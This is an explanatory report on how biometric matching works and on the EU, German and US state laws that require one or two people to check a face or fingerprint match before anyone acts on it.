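# Legal requirements for human review of biometric identification matches

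## How a biometric match is made and what a human is asked to check

Biometric identification uses a bodily characteristic, most often a face or a fingerprint, to work out who someone is. Police use it to identify people in surveillance footage, border agencies use it on travellers, and some shops and venues use it to spot people they want to keep out. The software sometimes picks the wrong person, and police have arrested people because of its mistakes. Many laws, court settlements and police policies therefore require a person to check the system's answer before anyone acts on it. For some uses, the European Union's AI Act requires two people to check. How much a check can achieve depends on how the system reached its answer and what it shows the reviewer.

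### From an image to a match

A search starts with a probe image, an image of an unknown person. Software finds the face, straightens it, and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that is similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. A fingerprint template traditionally records where the ridges end or fork and which way they run. The system then compares templates rather than images, and each comparison produces a similarity score.

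A biometric system reports a match when the similarity score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist who tests these systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. A score means little outside the algorithm that produced it. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2025 gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while one from 2014 gave 0.562, which was too low for a match on its scale. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) adds that a similarity score can't be read as a probability, so a reviewer who reads 0.98 as 98% certainty has misunderstood it.

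Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches (those between images of two different people) but more missed matches. According to NIST, some system owners set the threshold to limit how many candidates go to their human reviewers. In those systems, staffing partly determines which candidates get reviewed.

All this applies to two different tasks. One-to-one verification compares the probe with a single stored image to confirm a person's claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many identification searches a reference database of stored images for anyone who resembles the probe. The AI Act's special rules concern "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a database. *Recital 17*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, excludes verification from that term on the ground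 that it is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights.

Identification is also the harder task technically. When the person is not in the database, the algorithm has to give a low score to every single entry. If one comparison of two different people has a probability f of producing a false match, a search of N entries produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is roughly N × f while that product is small. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false match, and 10,000 visitors a day will produce about five. (The formula is a guide only: some algorithms keep the error rate of a search roughly constant as the database grows.)

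The false match rate, f, also varies between demographic groups. Grother reports that one 2023 algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. A reviewer using that algorithm would see false matches concentrated in particular groups, and the two people in each false match would often share a sex, an age band and a region of origin.

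### What appears on the reviewer's screen

In live use, cameras scan people as they pass and the system compares each face with a watchlist, a database of people someone is looking for. It raises an alert only when a score crosses the threshold. An operator or an officer in the street then has perhaps a few seconds to compare the two faces before the person has walked on. The reviewer sees only the few pairs that the system has already scored as alike.

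Retrospective use works on stored material, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and there is usually time to examine it carefully. The output also differs. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) distinguishes identification, where the system may flag a likely match for human review, from investigation, where it supplies a series of the highest-scoring images. This series is called a candidate list. Investigative systems usually apply no score threshold and return a fixed number of faces, whatever their scores.

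If the person in the probe image is not in the database, the search still returns a full list of candidates, and every face on it belongs to someone else. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. Only a reviewer who is prepared to answer "none of these" can keep an innocent lookalike out of the investigation.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after an analyst picked his photograph from a candidate list of this kind. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the search from court documents. Although the probe was a poor-quality surveillance still, the analyst ran it against about 49 million images, including Michigan driving licence and arrest photographs. Two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was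 also in the database but appeared on neither list, which might have been a reason to doubt the match. The analyst picked the expired photograph and reported several features consistent with the probe.

Some investigative tools do use a threshold, but the user can change it. In Grother's sketch of how Clearview AI's product works, a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the user may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads. The person reviewing those leads sees faces that the first setting excluded.

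### Why rare errors can make up a large share of alerts

Suppose 100,000 people pass a live camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 16 of the 20 and raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of the others, which makes about 10 false alerts. Grother's formula would give that false alert rate for a watchlist of 100 people at one false match per million comparisons. A reviewer then rejects 70% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones.

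| Invented example | Pass the camera | Trigger an alert | Remain after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 20 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Not on the watchlist | 99,980 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 26 | 17.4 |

The system raises no alert for 99.99% of unlisted people, but 10 of its 26 alerts, or 38%, identify the wrong person. The required human review catches most of these errors, leaving 3 false matches among the roughly 17 the reviewer confirms. That is still a high error rate if a confirmed match is enough to detain someone. The reviewer also rejects correct matches for one or two wanted people, in addition to the four the system missed.

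The result depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist turn up. If only 2 of the 100,000 are on it and everything else stays the same, including the accuracy of the software and the reviewer, the system produces about 1.6 true alerts and 10 false ones. After review, 1.4 true and 3 false remain, so about two-thirds of the confirmed matches are wrong. The 70% figure may be too high or too low for a particular reviewer, since accuracy at comparing faces varies widely between people.

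### Accuracy in tests and accuracy on poor images

The best algorithms do very well in NIST's tests. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) came first in most scenarios of the latest face search evaluation, including searches of 12 million mugshot identities, and reports more than 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives no absolute rates, but in early 2023 an Idemia algorithm matched 99.88% of faces correctly in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. For fingerprints, Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST* reports a miss rate of 0.03%, with false positives in at most 0.1% of searches, on index fingers in a database of 1.6 million images. Those prints were taken deliberately from known people, so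 the result does not show how accurately an algorithm would match a smudged mark from a crime scene.

Grother says that face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Police probe images often fail the last condition, and nobody can know in advance whether the person is in the database.

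*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) measured how often face recognition algorithms missed people in video who were not posing. In five of six data sets, the best 2024 algorithms missed 5% or fewer of the people, while the best 2015 algorithms had missed between 9% and 45%. On the sixth, news footage in which faces often turn away from the camera, the lowest miss rate was still 20%. In a separate long-range test, recognition was possible at 300 metres but fell off sharply at 650.

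Studies disagree somewhat about how poor images affect false matches. Grother shows very small faces, 32 by 24 pixels, getting high scores against the wrong people. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found nearly the opposite. They degraded computer-generated faces step by step and searched for them in a database of 167. Misses rose with blur and low resolution, while false matches peaked near the original quality, probably because degrading an image lowered all its scores. They tested only one open-source algorithm on a tiny database, so it would be unwise to assume that a blurred probe is unlikely to produce a false match.

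The disagreement matters less than it seems to for a reviewer with a candidate list. Where there is no threshold, a search that misses the right person still returns a page of other people's faces. Low resolution also makes it harder for the reviewer to compare faces. Merino and colleagues found that people performed at or below chance when only ten or five pixels separated the pupils.

### Three legal demands

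Legal requirements for human involvement take at least three forms, which discussions often conflate. A rule may require a person to check the match, require a person to review the resulting decision, such as an arrest or a refusal of entry, or require other evidence to support the identification. An agency can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the other two.

A reviewer checks a match by comparing the two images, and can catch a false match when the faces visibly differ. Grother thinks humans may be better than algorithms at ruling people out, for instance by spotting a small feature that appears in only one image, but he rates algorithms far superior on unfamiliar faces in general. A reviewer who has only the two images is therefore repeating the software's comparison, usually with less skill, and on a pair the software selected because the faces are alike. Close lookalikes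 will get through, and so will a correct match to a record that carries the wrong name. The check also cannot recover anyone the system failed to report, because the reviewer never sees that person.

Someone reviewing the decision rather than the match assumes the identification is right and asks whether the proposed action should go ahead. This review can catch an out-of-date watchlist entry or an arrest that is disproportionate to the offence. It will catch a false match only if the reviewer goes back to the images or the rest of the case. For example, a supervisor who reads "identified by facial recognition" in a report and approves the arrest has not checked whether the faces match.

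Corroboration is evidence, independent of the match, that links the person to the offence, such as phone records or stolen goods in their possession. Of the three demands, it has the best chance of exposing a false match between people who look alike, because it need not rest on appearance. Independence is essential because a witness who picks the suspect out of a set of photographs may be responding to the same resemblance that led the software to select the suspect. Many police policies indirectly call for corroboration by treating a match as an investigative lead, which requires further inquiry, rather than as an identification.

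Merino and colleagues count at least seven known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches and report that police in those cases often skipped ordinary steps such as checking alibis and collecting key evidence. In the Williams case, an analyst compared the faces, so the police would have complied with a rule requiring only that a person check the match.

Investigators working retrospectively normally have time to corroborate a match. An officer responding to a live alert does not, and the closest substitute is to stop the person and ask who they are. This may well reveal that the match is false, but only after police have stopped the wrong person.

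## European Union: when two people must verify an identification

The EU's two-person rule is in Article 14(5) of the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The rule applies to remote biometric identification, which the Act classes as high-risk and subjects to extra duties. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer (the organisation using the system) may take "no action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027. Some systems already in use by then may never have to comply, and governments may exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

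### What the words require

Other parts of the Act restrict police decisions with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, but the phrase "no action or decision" in Article 14(5) is broader. On its face, it applies to a guard approaching a customer, an officer stopping someone in the street, or a detective requesting a suspect's phone records. This is awkward for live use, because two people have to confirm the match before anyone can stop the person to ask who they are.

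The English text also lacks the word "solely", so a match that is only one of several reasons for acting still needs both reviewers. The German government describes the rule more narrowly in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a bill that would let investigators search the internet for a face or a voice. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, the rule bars only steps taken solely (*allein*) because of the system's identification. On that reading, police with any other evidence, however weak, could act without a second reviewer.

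Both reviewers must confirm the match, so the deployer may not act if one confirms it and the other is unsure. But the Act has no tie-break rule, and "at least two" doesn't limit how many people a deployer may ask. Police who showed a doubtful match to five colleagues and got two confirmations would satisfy the wording of the requirement but hardly its purpose.

Article 14 sets no test score, qualification or number of training hours for "competence, training and authority". Article 14(4) gives some idea of the intended meaning. It requires that the system enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Authority must at least include the power to reject a match, so an operator who needs a sergeant's permission to reject one probably lacks it. Competence should include skill at comparing faces, but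 Article 14 does not require anyone to measure that skill.

### How the duty reaches the organisation using the system

Article 14(5) is legally a design requirement that the provider has to meet first, although it looks like an instruction to the police force or shop that uses the system. It governs the oversight "measures" described in Article 14(3), which the provider either builds into the system before supplying it or identifies for the deployer to carry out.

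A provider could design the software so that a match stays locked until two different user accounts have confirmed it. It could instead let the software show every alert to a single operator, and state in the manual that a second person must check the match before anyone acts. Article 14(3) permits either approach. The second works only if the customer follows the manual, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement in Article 14(5) that the measures "ensure" the result.

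Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions (26(1)) and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (26(2)). Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. None of these paragraphs mentions a second reviewer, so that requirement applies to the deployer only through the provider's instructions. If the instructions omit it, the provider has broken the law, but it is less clear whether a deployer who followed them has.

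This gap does not apply to a police force that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, includes public authorities that do this, so the force has both sets of duties.

### Which searches the rule covers

The rule applies only to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers remote biometric identification and excludes one-to-one verification. If the person was "actively involved" in the identification, it is not remote and the rule does not apply.

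| Use | Does Article 14(5) cover it? | Could a law exempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a face from CCTV in a database of arrest photographs | Yes | Yes |
| A shop's ceiling cameras search everyone who walks in against a watchlist | Probably | No |
| A shop or stadium checks people against a watchlist at an entry gate | Probably not | Not needed |
| A passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in their own passport | No | Not needed |
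| Airport ceiling cameras search passengers against a police watchlist | Yes | Yes |

The rule is easiest to apply to police work. The European Commission gives the example of identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property, and says that point 1(a) is not limited to publicly accessible places. The Commission excludes software that only groups the faces within material from one crime scene, without consulting an outside database. Police can therefore use software to follow an unknown man through footage from one scene without a second reviewer, but the two-person rule applies when they search a database for his name.

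When a system returns a list of candidates, such as 200 faces, the more natural reading is that the identification is the face the analyst picks. The analyst can then count as one reviewer, and somebody else must be the second. Because the list itself does not identify anyone in the ordinary sense, a police force might argue that there is no "identification resulting from the system" to verify. That argument looks weak because it would exempt most retrospective police searches from the rule. The rule plainly includes those searches, since a system is classified by its purpose, which here is to find out who someone is.

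The Commission's closest examples to the shop concern stadiums. It treats wall and ceiling cameras that help identify offenders after an incident as remote. It does not treat a camera used to spot banned supporters at the entrance as remote, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. A shop with cameras over an open door is more like the first example, since its customers walk past them. If the shop installed a gate and made each customer face a camera, it could rely on the second example and do without the two reviewers. That result is odd, because a customer wrongly matched at a gate is no better off than one wrongly matched in an aisle. A court might well take a stricter view than the Commission.

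If the rule covers a shop with only one guard, a second trained person would need to confirm each alert before the guard approached anyone. Even with two reviewers, the system could still be unlawful, because the high-risk list applies only to uses that other EU and national law permits, and data protection law heavily restricts biometric searches of customers.

The passport gate is outside the rule because it only checks that the traveller is the person in the passport. The Commission treats a roadside check of a driver's fingerprint against an identity card in the same way. If the gate also searched a watchlist, that would be identification, but the traveller would still be standing in front of a camera on purpose, so the stadium-gate reasoning would probably keep it out of point 1(a). Point 7 of Annex III separately makes identification at borders high-risk, which triggers the general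 oversight duties but not the two-person rule.

These requirements apply only if the software is an AI system. The German parliament's research service points out in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) that the Act does not count programs that run entirely on rules written by people as AI systems. Modern face recognition qualifies because it learns from data, but an older fingerprint matcher with hand-written rules might not.

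### What "separately" still demands

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the two-person rule easier to satisfy. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences. The two reviewers may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. The small shop could therefore use a second reviewer at a monitoring company, and neither reviewer would have to write a report.

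A recital guides interpretation but cannot override an article, so the word "separately" must still have some effect. At a minimum, each reviewer has to compare the images personally and reach a conclusion. One person using two accounts would not meet this requirement, nor would a supervisor who approves the first reviewer's report without opening the images.

The text is less clear about whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. A weak reading allows this as long as two people's confirmations are logged, but a stricter reading is probably better. "At least two natural persons" already requires two people, so "separately" adds little unless it restricts how one check may influence the other. If each reviewer accepts 3 of every 10 false matches, about 1 in 10 will get past both when their mistakes are independent, compared with 3 in 10 when the second always agrees with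 the first.

However, neither Article 14 nor the recital requires the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second, and the permission to rely on automatic logs is consistent with the weak reading. The Act's logging rules require a record of who verified each match, but two names in a log do not show that the second person assessed it independently.

### The exemption for police, border and asylum authorities

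Article 14(5) exempts systems used for law enforcement, border control, migration or asylum from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers applying it there disproportionate. Recital 73 refers to the "specificities" of these areas but does not define them.

A false match in policing, border control or asylum can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, which is a reason to require a second reviewer. The argument for an exemption is that an officer may be alone at a border post at night, or that an alert may concern a dangerous suspect who will be gone in seconds. Recital 73 weakens this argument by making compliance easier. If the second reviewer can work elsewhere and the software can record both checks automatically, the requirement is disproportionate only when the burden is unusual. In practice, an exemption could mean that a private company needs two reviewers for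 its ceiling cameras while the police outside need only one.

Only the law can set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate, so a police chief cannot waive it for convenience. The Act leaves open whether the law must mention the rule expressly, and whether it may exempt a whole field or only certain situations. Because proportionality normally depends on circumstances, a blanket exemption would be hard to justify for a retrospective search that an analyst has days to complete.

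The exemption removes only the requirement that at least two people separately verify an identification. The rest of Article 14 still applies, as does the deployer's duty to assign oversight to someone competent. It is uncertain whether one person must still confirm each match before anyone acts, though the exemption's narrow wording makes that the more natural reading.

### Germany's 2026 bills

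Article 14(5) does not require a country to notify anyone when it uses the exemption, and clear examples of its use are hard to find. Germany is a good test case because its government proposed several new biometric search powers in 2026.

The criminal procedure bill that the German federal government sent to parliament on 1 July would add § 98d to the code. Investigators could compare a suspect's or witness's face or voice with publicly accessible material on the internet if they suspected an offence of considerable significance and other methods would be much harder or hopeless. They could not search live streams. A prosecutor would have to order the search, or approve it within 48 hours if the police had started it in an emergency.

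Section 98d does not declare the two-person rule disproportionate, and the government's memorandum lists Article 14(5) among the requirements that apply directly to these searches, so the bill does not use the exemption. But the memorandum describes the rule as inapplicable where it would cause disproportionate effort (*unverhältnismäßigen Aufwand*). It omits the condition that EU or national law must consider the rule disproportionate. An overworked police unit might read this wording as permission to decide for itself. The memorandum cannot change the AI Act, which is an EU regulation, but investigators may well consult the memorandum more often.

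According to the memorandum, investigators must check whether the faces really correspond in form and whether the image found online is genuine rather than AI-generated before they may use the hit as a starting point for further inquiries. The defence can later challenge their assessment, and in doubtful cases the court will need an expert report by trial. None of this is in § 98d itself, and the memorandum does not specify how many investigators must do the check. The search record that § 98d requires would list the software, the time, the data and the police unit, but not the people who reviewed the result.

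Other German proposals raise the same question. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, list spring drafts that would give internet search powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and the asylum office, which would use them to identify people without a valid passport. All these uses are in fields where the exemption is available. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they want the government to withdraw the drafts and ban such systems altogether, mainly because they involve the mass collection of faces. At a committee hearing on three government bills on 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026).

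Pressure for an exemption is likely to be greatest in live use, where officers may not have time for a second check. Germany is also moving toward live use. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported in July that a new Federal Police Act would allow biometric comparison in real time. That month's vote went wrong, but the act won the necessary majority in the Bundestag on 25 September, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

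### What binds police even with an exemption

The Act's separate limits on police decisions still apply under the exemption. Article 5 allows police to use live remote identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating people suspected of certain serious crimes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5(3) requires a court or independent authority to approve each use beforehand. In a genuine emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Article 5(3) also prohibits basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

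According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices link that last condition to Article 14. An arrest based on an identification without further checks, including verification by two people, would violate that condition. The link has little effect for now because Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 14(5) will not apply until December 2027. Even then, a national exemption could remove the requirement for a second person.

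Article 26(10) covers retrospective use of biometric identification by police. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a court or a suitable administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, an exception that probably covers many ordinary CCTV searches. Police must limit each search to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and again may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

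Both articles depend heavily on the word "solely". Neither makes clear whether an arrest is still based solely on the software's output when one officer has looked at the two faces and agreed with the match. A police lawyer would say it is not, because a human has made a judgement. A defence lawyer would say that the officer has only repeated the software's comparison, and that the arrest needs some evidence besides resemblance. The bans are also narrower than Article 14(5) in another way, since putting someone under observation or opening an inquiry may have no adverse legal effect.

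Until the high-risk rules apply, retrospective police searches fall mainly under Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police use of personal data. Article 11 requires countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may authorise such decisions by law, but must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. Article 11(2) also requires suitable safeguards where the decision relies on biometric data.

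Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the counterpart for shops and other private users. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and legal authorisation, but they are narrower for biometric data. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

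The Court of Justice was similarly strict in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a shop might be making automated decisions if its guards eject everyone the system flags. However, a single reviewer who actually rejects bad matches would probably satisfy Article 22.

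### Dates, older systems and penalties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. That includes Article 26(10), for which the German bill still gives August 2026. The omnibus did not amend Article 14. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages, and there are none in that article.

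Systems that reach the EU market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Orrick notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system is unchanged. A police force with an old system therefore has until then to arrange for a second reviewer. A shop that installs a system in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it may never need a second reviewer, which gives private buyers a reason to buy before the deadline. Whether older systems remain exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the matching algorithm, as vendors often do, counts as a substantial modification.

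Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Each country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so in some countries a police force that skips the second reviewer may face no fine.

There is little guidance on how to carry out the check. The European Commission's examples help to decide which systems are remote, but do not cover how two reviewers should work or what each may see. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that complies with a finished standard would normally be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the standard's wording could matter as much as the recital's. Orrick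 cites difficulty with technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

### Older duties to have an expert check a hit

EU law required human checks of biometric hits long before the AI Act, and for some databases it provides for an expert to do them. Eurodac holds the fingerprints, and now the facial images, of asylum applicants and irregular migrants. Article 38 of the 2024 Eurodac Regulation provides for fingerprint hits to be checked in the receiving country by a fingerprint expert, who must be specifically trained in the kinds of comparison that Eurodac makes. It also provides for a check of facial image hits.

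The Schengen Information System, a shared database of alerts on people and objects, has a similar rule for crime-scene fingerprints. Police can enter prints from the scene of a terrorist or other serious crime without knowing whose they are. If someone's fingerprints later produce a hit, Article 41 of Regulation 2018/1862 requires the authorities to establish that person's identity under national law and an expert to verify that the stored prints belong to that person.

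Prüm II, a 2024 regulation, lets national police forces search each other's DNA, fingerprint and face databases. A search returns matches without names. Under Article 47, the country holding the record sends the person's core data, such as their name and date of birth, only after qualified staff in the requesting country have manually confirmed the match. A reviewer who catches a false match can therefore keep an innocent person's name from being sent to a foreign police force.

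These provisions require expertise or qualifications but not a second reviewer, and Article 14(5) will not always add that requirement. An asylum applicant who places their fingers on a scanner is actively involved, so a Eurodac search with those prints is probably not remote identification. A search with a print from a crime scene could be, since the person who left it took no part in the search. The AI Act may eventually require two reviewers for such a search, unless the law exempts the police. The older rule would still require one of them to be an expert.

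## United States: what state laws require of the reviewer

The United States has no general federal law on who must check a biometric match. States make rules for their own police and agencies, and federal agencies write their own policies. Washington, Colorado, Utah and Maryland have statutes that deal with the reviewer directly. All four concern face matching and apply only to public bodies.

State laws differ most in what the reviewer must examine. Washington and Colorado require someone to review the decision an agency makes using biometric identification, while Utah and Maryland require someone to check the match itself.

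| | Washington | Colorado | Utah | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of review | Decision | Decision | Match | Match |
| Minimum number of reviewers | One | One | Two | One |
| Training | The system, its output and the review duty | Periodic training for users | Face comparison and implicit bias, though a supervisor giving the second opinion may have neither | A state programme, every year |
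| Timing | Not specified | Not specified | Before police receive the result | Before any use in a criminal investigation |
| If reviewers disagree | No rule | No rule | Police hear that the search found nothing | No rule |

### Washington and Colorado: a trained person with authority

Section 43.386.030 of the Revised Code of Washington, *Meaningful human review* (2020), requires state and local agencies that use face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people to ensure that those decisions get "meaningful human review". The section lists decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, insurance, education enrolment, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care, or basic necessities such as food and water, as well as decisions that affect civil rights.

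Washington's list of covered decisions fits a benefits office better than a detective, because criminal justice isn't provided or denied the way a loan is. An arrest presumably counts, since it affects civil rights. But a detective who picks a face from a candidate list and starts asking questions about that person has probably not yet made a covered decision. Washington's law therefore probably requires no review at that stage, while the EU's two-person rule would already apply.

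The Revised Code of Washington's *Facial Recognition* (2021) defines meaningful human review as "review or oversight by one or more individuals" who have had the required training and have authority to alter the decision. The authority requirement serves much the same purpose as the one in the EU's AI Act. The rest of the definition is loose. One reviewer is enough, and that person may be the one who ran the search. The words "or oversight" suggest that a supervisor who monitors a unit's work in general might qualify without looking at each case. The law also doesn't specify when the review must happen, so an agency could argue that letting people challenge a decision afterwards is enough.

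Section 43.386.060 of the Revised Code of Washington (2020) requires agencies to periodically train everyone who operates the system or handles personal data obtained from it. The training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, how to interpret and act on its output, and, where relevant, the review requirement. Comparing faces is not a listed topic, though an agency could include it under interpreting the output. The section does not set a minimum number of hours, require a test, or specify how many false matches a reviewer should be able to catch. A reviewer who had attended the training and had the power to reject matches would satisfy the law even if they accepted every match for a year. A detective with the same training would also satisfy it if they made an arrest based on an analyst's report without looking at either image.

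Quartz reported that a Microsoft employee wrote Washington's law and that the company lobbied hard for it. Legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota then took up bills with nearly identical language on human review, and Microsoft lobbied for those too. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that such laws would be more useful if they made reviewers follow guidelines. He suggested basing these on the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's standards for image comparison and training, which would have given reviewers a method that Washington's law lacks. Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Washington objected to the human review clause altogether, because people routinely defer to a computer's output instead of using their own judgement. The law's requirements for reviewers' training and authority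 do little to prevent this.

Colorado enacted the same model in 2022. Section 24-18-303, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service*, repeats Washington's duty almost word for word in a single sentence. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022), an agency must also test the system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with significant effects. That requirement applies to the software, so an agency could test its algorithm thoroughly without finding out whether its reviewers can tell two similar faces apart.

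Neither Washington's sections on review and training nor Colorado's one-sentence duty sets any consequence for failing to do the review. Someone arrested after such a failure would have to look elsewhere in the law for a remedy.

### Utah: a second opinion before police see the result

Utah regulates the check itself. The procedure, in the Utah Code's *Government use of facial recognition system with image database* (2021), runs as follows:

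1. A police agency sends a written request to the government body that holds the images. The request must be for a felony, a violent crime, a threat to life, or the identification of someone who is dead, incapacitated or at risk. In a criminal case it must include facts showing a fair probability that the person in the image is connected to the crime.
2. A trained employee of the body that holds the images, or has access to them, runs the search.
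3. If the system indicates a possible match, the employee makes an "independent visual comparison" and decides whether it is a probable match.
4. If it is, the employee seeks a second opinion from another trained employee or from their own supervisor.
5. If the second person agrees, the employee reports the result to the police. If the second person disagrees, the employee reports that the search returned no results.

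Of the four statutes, this is the only one that involves two people in the check and specifies what they must do if they disagree. It also keeps the candidate list from the detective, who might otherwise choose the face that best fits a theory of the case. The separation is imperfect because the employee who compares the faces also receives the police account of the crime, which is irrelevant to whether two photographs show the same person.

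Utah's rule on disagreement protects people who resemble the suspect. If one employee accepts a match and the other rejects it, the detective never learns of it and so cannot act on it. The statute does not require a second look when the first employee rejects a true match. Utah therefore accepts more missed suspects in return for fewer false matches, which seems the right tradeoff for a procedure that can end in an arrest.

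The protection that the second opinion adds is less certain. The Utah Legislature's *Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) defines a trained employee as someone trained to make face comparisons and identifications who has also completed implicit bias training. A supervisor need not meet that definition. A small agency could therefore have one trained analyst and a manager who signs off on the analyst's conclusions. Under the act, the agency may return only a result that "all trained employees" agree on, but in such an agency the analyst would be the only trained employee.

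The act also uses "independent" only once, to require that the first employee's comparison be independent of the software. The second person gives a "second opinion", and the act does not require them to form it without knowing the first. They could hardly avoid knowing it, because the first employee asks for a second opinion only after finding a probable match. An agency could hide the first opinion by mixing in some pairs that the first employee had rejected, but the act doesn't require this.

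Utah's practice may have been even less independent. While the bill was before the legislature, Brian Redd, head of the State Bureau of Investigation, described the existing policy in Government Technology's *Utah Bill Looks to Tighten Grip on Facial Recognition Use*. He said that when the system returned results, two FBI-trained analysts "work together to confirm the information". Two people who examine and discuss a pair of photographs together may notice more than either would alone, but they may also produce one shared judgement, especially if the more senior analyst speaks first. Redd's description is too brief to show which happened, and the act permits both.

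The act covers police searches only when they use an image database that a government body maintains, containing pictures it took of people who were dealing with it, such as driving licence photographs. It excludes publicly available information, so a detective who searched a private company's collection of photographs from the web would seem to need no second opinion under the act.

Police who send a case to a prosecutor must disclose in writing whether they used face recognition and how. They must also hand over the information they received under the paragraph on disagreement, which can only be a report that the search found nothing. This looks like a drafting error, because the act has no matching duty for a confirmed result. A defence lawyer who is told "no results" can't tell whether the search found nothing or two analysts disagreed. The act itself contains no penalty for skipping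 a step and no rule that excludes the resulting evidence from court.

### Maryland: verification before any use

Of the four laws, Maryland's 2024 law requires review for the widest range of uses. Under section 2-503 of the Maryland Code, a trained individual must independently verify a face recognition result before anyone uses it "for any purpose in relation to a criminal investigation". That would include looking up the person's address or showing their photograph to a witness. Under Washington's law, a detective could do a good deal of work before any review was required.

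The law requires only one verifier and does not define "independently". It could mean independently of the software, in which case the analyst who ran the search could verify the result by carefully comparing the two faces. It could also mean independently of that analyst, which would require a second person. The second reading makes better sense when the system returns a candidate list, because the analyst has already chosen a face from the list and repeating that choice would hardly be independent verification.

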